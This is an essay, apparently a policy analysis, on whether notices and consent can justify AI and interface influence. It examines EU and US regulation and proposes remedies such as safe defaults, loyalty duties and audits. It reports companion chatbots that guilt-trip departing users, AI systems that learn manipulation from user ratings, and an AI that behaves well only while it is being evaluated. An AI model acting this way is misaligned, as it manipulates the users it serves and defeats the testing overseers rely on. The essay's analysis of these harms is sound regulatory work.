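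The option to leave is a much weaker safeguard when people cannot tell that they have been influenced. Participants in the moving-dots experiment underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, so they had no particular reason to leave it. Influence can also affect the decision to leave, as when companion apps answer a goodbye with a plea to stay. And leaving prevents further influence but does not undo earlier influence.

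Being free to leave is not the same as giving consent. Patients can walk out of a clinic at any time, but the doctor still needs their consent to operate. Staying can count as consent only if people understand what they are accepting.

### Unavoidable influence and paternalism

Some influence is unavoidable, so requiring consent to all of it would rule out ordinary activities such as opening a shop. Every menu has a first item, and every form has a default, even if it is blank. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, points out that even the weather nudges people, and concludes that it makes sense to object to particular nudges but not to nudging in general.

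Some influence is inevitable, but that does not justify every deliberate use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the need to choose some color for a button does not justify testing hundreds of colors to find the one that gets the most people to click something they will regret.

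The subway example does not show which deliberate influences require consent. Jones's push is clearly wrong because it harms his rival, but a café owner who deliberately picks a cheerful color for the walls seems to wrong nobody. The argument about disclosure therefore needs an account of which influences are objectionable without consent.

Regulation also has to avoid becoming paternalistic. Solove thinks most privacy consent is a fiction, but he would keep it because some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services. He holds that autonomy requires some freedom to choose, even badly or in imperfect conditions. If regulators ignored consent whenever people couldn't resist an influence, they might stop adults from enjoying horror films. Sunstein, drawing on John Stuart Mill, adds that people usually know more than outsiders about what is good for them.

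Sunstein uses this point against manipulators too. A company that steers a user toward a purchase overrides that person's judgment without knowing their situation, usually for its own benefit. Banning a method of influence can also leave people's options intact. If a shop may not preselect travel insurance, customers can still buy it. But sometimes the method is what people are paying for. A horror film that could not frighten anyone would be useless to its audience, so a ban on the method would be hard to defend against the charge of paternalism.

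Solove proposes a compromise for data collection that he calls murky consent. Dubious consent would give companies only a weak permission, which regulators could declare invalid. Companies would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks. A similar rule for influence might let a user enjoy a flattering chatbot without permitting it to use the flattery to sell things. The rule would still be somewhat paternalistic, because someone other than the user would have to decide which risks are unreasonable.

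### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

One way to identify objectionable influences is to ask which are manipulative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. In the paper's view, an influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware. Disclosure that makes people aware of the influence therefore ends the manipulation, though the influence may still be wrong for another reason.

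How much disclosure it takes to end the manipulation depends on what people have to be aware of. A one-line notice is enough if they only have to know that an influence exists, but some influences stay hidden after any notice if people also have to know when they are being influenced.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different problem, which is that people commonly call guilt trips and nagging manipulative even though both are hard to miss. The manipulator's intention can also be obvious, as when a teenager nags for a new phone.

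The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation in terms of the manipulator's attitude. Manipulators, on his account, choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. He calls this indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*. Influence can be manipulative in this sense even when it is openly disclosed. The definition fits systems that select whatever wording gets the most clicks, but it may be too broad. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview may not care whether the clothes reveal a reason to hire them, and few people would call that manipulation.

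In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) doubts that any single definition covers every case. His narrower definition describes manipulation as trickery that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. A broader one replaces "trickery" with "influence", which also covers guilt trips. Sunstein admits that this version covers slightly too much, and a lot depends on what counts as respect.

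In his earlier article, he argued that manipulation should usually be transparent but that transparency is not enough to make it acceptable. If a cinema chain announced that its previews contained subliminal advertisements, people could still fairly object. The announcement would let them avoid the cinema, but anyone who stayed would still be unable to think about advertisements they could not see.

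Whether an influence is manipulative and whether someone has authorized it are separate questions. The alcoholic's wife may manipulate him with his full consent. Users may also not have validly consented to an influence that stops being manipulative once a company discloses it, for example because they never understood how well it works.

### Three cases

A donation page might preset an amount and say that it does so to encourage giving. Susser and colleagues' definition would not count this as manipulation if people notice the statement. Sunstein's answer depends on whether they can easily change the amount. He worries more about car rental sites that preselect expensive insurance, particularly when the terms are unclear or hard to change. For Klenk, it would matter whether the charity chose the amount as sincere advice or only because it raised the most money.

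Consent is relatively easy to establish here, because donors can see the outcome before they agree to it. A donor who notices the amount, can change it in a second and leaves it alone has probably authorized the payment, even if they would have given less without a default. Donors who hurry past without seeing the amount have not authorized it.

A companion app is harder to judge, even if the user has asked it to be engaging. Sunstein argues that a feed designed to maximize engagement can be manipulative, partly because many users would choose something else on reflection. That objection is weaker here because the user seems to have chosen engagement. But "engaging" could mean enjoyable to talk to or difficult to leave, and a user who asks for good conversation has not agreed to a chatbot that acts hurt when they say goodbye. Such a guilt trip may be too open to count as manipulation under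 Susser and colleagues' definition, though it would count under Sunstein's broader one.

Suppose instead that the user explicitly asks the app to try to stop them from leaving, perhaps because they enjoy the drama. They have consented to the method as well, and ignoring that would be paternalistic. But a later goodbye may be part of the game or may withdraw that consent, and the two are hard to distinguish. The user could settle this beforehand by choosing a phrase that always ends the conversation. Otherwise, the app should treat a goodbye as sincere, since the user would lose only a bit of fun if it wasn't.

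The last case is an image with tiny alterations that bias a split-second choice. Suppose a website announces that it has optimized photographs of two politicians to influence visitors, then asks which politician looks more trustworthy. Visitors know about the influence but cannot see the alterations or feel their effect, so even Susser and colleagues might call it hidden. The alterations reveal no reason to trust either politician, so Klenk's definition would also count them as manipulation if the designers don't care whether they reveal one. Sunstein could compare them to the cinema's announced subliminal advertisements.

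People can still consent to look at such images. Volunteers in an experiment might agree to let researchers bias their answers, and to learn the direction only afterwards, because nothing important depends on those answers. Visitors to a political website have much less reason to agree, and they cannot consent to being swayed toward a particular politician unless the site says which one it favors.

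The effect on each visitor would probably be small, as it was in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, and a visitor might reasonably not care about such a slight bias in their own judgment. But if many small shifts decided an election, the result would affect people who never saw the photographs, and the visitors cannot consent on their behalf.

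## Laws that inform users and laws that restrict design

Many small shifts can add up to harm for people who never agreed to the influence. Consent cannot justify it in that case, but a law can restrict it. Many recent rules on AI and social media instead require companies to inform users, which protects them only if they can act on the information in time. Other rules forbid certain designs whether or not people know about them. The table shows the main rules in the European Union, California and New York as of December 2026.

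| Rule | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people when they deal with an AI, and label deepfakes | Applies since August 2, 2026 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Have a legal basis, such as informed consent, for using personal data | Applies since May 2018 |
| California SB 243 | AI notices and break reminders in companion chatbots | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
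| New York's AI companion law | Repeated AI notices | In effect since November 5, 2025 |
| California AB 56 | Health warnings on social media for minors | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No harmful manipulation by AI | Applies since February 2, 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No manipulative interfaces on online platforms | Applies since February 17, 2024 |
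| EU Digital Fairness Act | Limits on manipulative and addictive design | Planned, not law |

### Notices, reminders and consent

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies must design chatbots so that people learn they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Generative AI systems must also mark their output in a form that software can detect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, postponed this marking duty only for systems on the market before August 2, 2026, and until December 2. Companies that break the transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The rules do not depend on the guidelines that explain them, which apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the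 content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

Article 50 does not require companies to disclose what a chatbot is trying to get people to do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing this roughly halved the chatbot's influence, while a plain AI label did not reduce it. The AI Act also has a rule on training, but it covers the staff of companies that make or use AI, not their customers. The 2026 regulation weakened this rule, so companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

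California's SB 243 requires a notice that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. New York requires an AI notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, for users of any age. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a similar notice had no detectable effect, even though it stayed on screen throughout the conversation. They also cite a New York bill, S9051B, whose title describes a ban on companion features considered unsafe for minors. Such a ban would restrict design rather than add a notice.

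The influence these notices might counter can also take effect in much less than three hours. After only five minutes of chat, a companion app's appeal to curiosity kept people from leaving. The reminders may still help by interrupting very long sessions, but they come too late to counter most fast influence.

California's AB 56 has a similar problem. It requires a health warning when a minor first opens a social media app each day, and a longer one that the user cannot dismiss after three hours of use and every hour after that. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, adults who received no bonus used the tracked apps for about two hours and 24 minutes a day in total, so a participant with average use would not have seen the longer warning. Many teenagers use social media more than that, but the warning would still miss short, frequent visits.

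In the United States, laws that inform users are not always easier to defend in court than laws that restrict design. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required platforms to warn minors about the effects of social media, finding that it probably violated the platforms' freedom of speech.

The GDPR relies on informed choice but also restricts how companies may ask for consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked does not count as consent. European privacy regulators also consider dark patterns a breach of the GDPR's fairness principle, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. But Grossman and colleagues found that a cookie banner can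 comply with the law and still draw attention to the button that permits data sharing.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behavior in a harmful way. The ban applies only when several conditions are all met, and *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains each one. According to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say.

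The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The guidelines define "subliminal" broadly. The term covers images shown too briefly to notice and influence whose workings or effects the person isn't aware of, which is similar to the definition Bermúdez and colleagues proposed. Drawing attention away from something can also count.

"Purposefully manipulative" techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities. Despite the name, no human has to intend the manipulation, because a system can learn it from its training data or from the ratings people give its answers. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the system's provider has taken appropriate precautions. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information, but a chatbot's accidental errors usually do not count, particularly if the company has told users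 about the chatbot's limitations. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025), manipulation is difficult to define in practice, and chatbots can draw on earlier conversations and on users' tendency to trust them.

The technique must also aim at, or result in, a material distortion of behavior, which the guidelines contrast with "a minor influence". Changes in opinions and beliefs can count. Authorities can act before the distortion happens if it is likely enough. They normally consider how the system would affect an average member of the group it targets, but if it tailors its manipulation to individuals, they can consider how it affects a particular person.

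The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, such a decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behavior. Few notices explain those possible effects on behavior. For the ban to apply, people must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Experimenters establish this with a comparison group, but a regulator investigating a product already in use will rarely have one.

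Finally, the behavior must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as severity, duration and the vulnerability of those affected. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that puts users at risk of suicide by making them emotionally dependent. The law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, lists systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, including companion apps that increase engagement without manipulation and systems that use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking.

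A plea that keeps someone chatting for another minute is manipulative but hardly causes significant harm by itself. Many such pleas together might count as significant harm, because the European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the ban in the AI Act's introduction, includes harms that build up over time.

Recital 29 also covers techniques that people are aware of but "are not able to control or resist". Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. A company therefore cannot escape the ban just by showing that its users knew about the influence. The guidelines repeat this point, and one of their footnotes adds that deepfakes and chatbots may in some cases fall under the ban even if people have seen a notice.

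At the same time, the guidelines recommend clear disclosure as a way to avoid breaking the law. These two positions are compatible if a notice counts only to the extent that it works. The guidelines expect companies to take "effective and verifiable measures" against harmful manipulation, which a regulator could interpret as requiring evidence that the measures work. A company that relied on a warning like the one in the autocomplete study would not have that evidence.

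### Why small effects escape the ban

The ban is hard to apply when an influence has a small effect on many people. Suppose a travel website's AI finds a way to present insurance that raises the share of customers who buy a useless €20 policy from 10% to 12%. With 10 million customers, 200,000 more people buy the policy and lose €4 million in total, but nobody loses more than €20. If the presentation didn't deter anyone who would otherwise have bought the policy, it caused only one in six of the purchases, so an individual buyer can't show that they would otherwise have declined.

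The guidelines count the number of people affected as a reason to consider a harm significant, but they add that "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". A loss of €20 is probably too small to qualify. Looking at the average customer doesn't show significant harm either, because 98 out of 100 would have made the same choice anyway.

The company could easily measure the effect. Showing each version to about 3,800 customers would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A regulator would need the company's records or permission to run the same experiment.

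This narrow scope is partly deliberate. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the European Commission gives the size of the fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly. Consumer law can deal with many smaller harms. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it doesn't require significant harm. The travel website might therefore break that law, although the average-consumer standard could be an obstacle there too.

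The directive doesn't offer this alternative for political opinions, because it covers only commercial decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm as the AI Act defines it. A slanted autocomplete tool may distort writers' opinions, but it does them no obvious physical, psychological or financial harm.

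### Rules for platforms and addictive design

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require significant harm, so it could cover influence that the AI Act misses. However, it excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. It also applies only to platforms that publicly share their users' content, so it normally wouldn't cover a companion app in which people talk only to a chatbot.

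In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could pay for a blue checkmark that users might take as proof of a verified identity. The checkmark was a misleading label, so an accurate one might solve the problem, but a label is less likely to work against addictive design. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not done enough about the risks of features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. It said these features can put users on autopilot and that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. This case rests on a different part of the Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

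The planned Digital Fairness Act may fill some of the gaps. In 2025 the Commission held a public consultation that covered dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization, and it scheduled a proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to approve any proposal.

### Banning designs and changing defaults

Lawmakers can ban a design that is clearly harmful. Since 2014, the EU has barred shops from charging for extras through a preselected option, and customers who paid that way can get their money back. This protects people who never noticed the option. But a list of banned designs covers only known tricks, and a machine can search for new ones. Broad bans could also remove features people value or, in the United States, conflict with free speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's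 limits on personalized feeds for minors but blocked a rule about displaying like counts. Before banning a design, lawmakers should know how often people regret the choices it leads to, what they would lose without it, and whether companies would replace it with something just as harmful.

A safe default keeps a feature off until the user turns it on. Autoplay, notifications and AI writing suggestions could all work this way. Defaults influence people even when they know about them, so a safe default doesn't depend on user awareness to work.

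Companies can undermine such a default by persuading people to change it. Since 2010, American banks have needed customers' permission before charging overdraft fees on everyday debit card payments. The legal scholar Lauren Willis described in 2013 how banks pushed customers to give this permission, and many of those who overdrew most frequently did. A protective default therefore needs limits on how often and how insistently a company may ask people to switch. Regulators also have to know which default suits most users. To find out, they could have people choose without a preselected option, ask them some weeks later whether they are satisfied, and set the default to the choice that the most people made and were still satisfied with.

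### Duties of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would require companies to act in their users' interests, as doctors and lawyers must. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed such duties for online companies that collect personal data. The duty could cover tactics nobody has thought of yet. A company with this duty could not have its chatbot recommend a worse book because the publisher had paid.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that companies funded by advertising already owe duties to their shareholders that conflict with loyalty to users. A social network earns more by keeping people scrolling, whereas a doctor doesn't usually earn more by keeping patients ill. Loyalty is also vague, because a user may enjoy a chatbot's flattery now and later wish it had been honest, and it isn't clear which of these wishes a loyal company should serve.

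Lawmakers could test how vague the duty is by giving several independent experts the same conversations and asking which replies were disloyal. In the DISARM study, two researchers who labeled manipulative tactics agreed only moderately, so experts may also disagree about disloyalty. Judging whether a company took money for a recommendation would be much easier, so a narrow duty that covers hidden payments could work even if a general one does not.

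### Testing outcomes and auditing rewards

Regulators could instead require companies to test a system's influence before release. Some people would use the planned version and others a neutral one, and the company would have to show that the planned version did not lead people to worse choices. Nobody would need to name the tactic or detect it. The test would include any notice the company relied on, so the notice would count only if it worked. Companies could choose how to pass. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could reduce flattery by offering several perspectives or asking questions before it takes the user's side.

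The European Union's AI Act offers a partial precedent for regulating manipulation. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. A company can break this ban without intending such images if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule for manipulation would need a measure of bad outcomes, which is harder to agree on. A test that penalized every change of mind would also penalize chatbots for correcting false beliefs with good information.

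Cost is another serious objection. Companies update AI systems constantly, and testing each update on thousands of people would delay useful improvements and favor large companies. Regulators could limit the requirement to widely used services and major changes. A system might also behave better during a test than afterwards. The European Commission describes an AI that learns to recognize when it is being evaluated and stops its undesired behavior until the evaluation ends. Before relying on such tests, regulators would need evidence that the results predict what happens after release.

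Auditors could look for manipulation after an app's release by examining when it gives users likes, notifications or prizes, and what goal the company trained the system to pursue. Users can't easily do this, because they don't see the rewards they miss. Salvi and colleagues write that auditing shopping chatbots is hard without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take steps to prevent companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this provision before the bill passed.

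In 2024, after the European Commission raised concerns about its addictive effect, TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a program that rewarded users with points for activities such as watching videos. Users could easily see the points, whereas rewards that an AI times for each user would be visible only in the company's records. The EU's AI Office has the power to demand information from some AI companies, including those that build chatbots on their own general-purpose models, and to inspect their premises. If a company refuses, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

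An irregular schedule doesn't prove manipulation, because messages from friends also arrive unpredictably. Audits can also expose trade secrets and private conversations. To find out whether audits are worth this risk, researchers could give auditors unlabeled records from steered and neutral versions of the same app and count how often they correctly identify the version. George and colleagues' method of modeling users' preferences would be a good one to test this way.

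### Reasons to keep disclosure

Disclosure can be worth requiring even if it does not help people resist. It makes companies accountable because others can check a public statement. If a company declares that nobody pays for its chatbot's recommendations and a leaked contract shows otherwise, regulators can punish the false statement without proving that it changed anyone's choice. Having to disclose a practice can also discourage it, as with the advisers who turned down conflicts of interest.

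Researchers need disclosure as well. They can't measure how AI-generated images or paid recommendations affect people if they can't identify them. The machine-readable marks under Article 50 could help even if no user looks at them. X's 2025 fine was also partly for failing to give researchers and the public enough access to data and advertising records.

Disclosure can also help people avoid a service, as the flattery warnings might. Someone comparing two chatbots has more time to think than someone in the middle of a conversation. To help with this choice, a notice should appear before people sign up and report measured effects, such as how often users of each chatbot end up with sponsored products.

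The main risk is that disclosure replaces better protection. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels may give a false sense of protection, and a company could point to its label when someone complains of harm. Lawmakers can prevent this by stating that a notice does not excuse a harmful design, and by crediting a company for a notice only when tests show that the notice reduces the harm.
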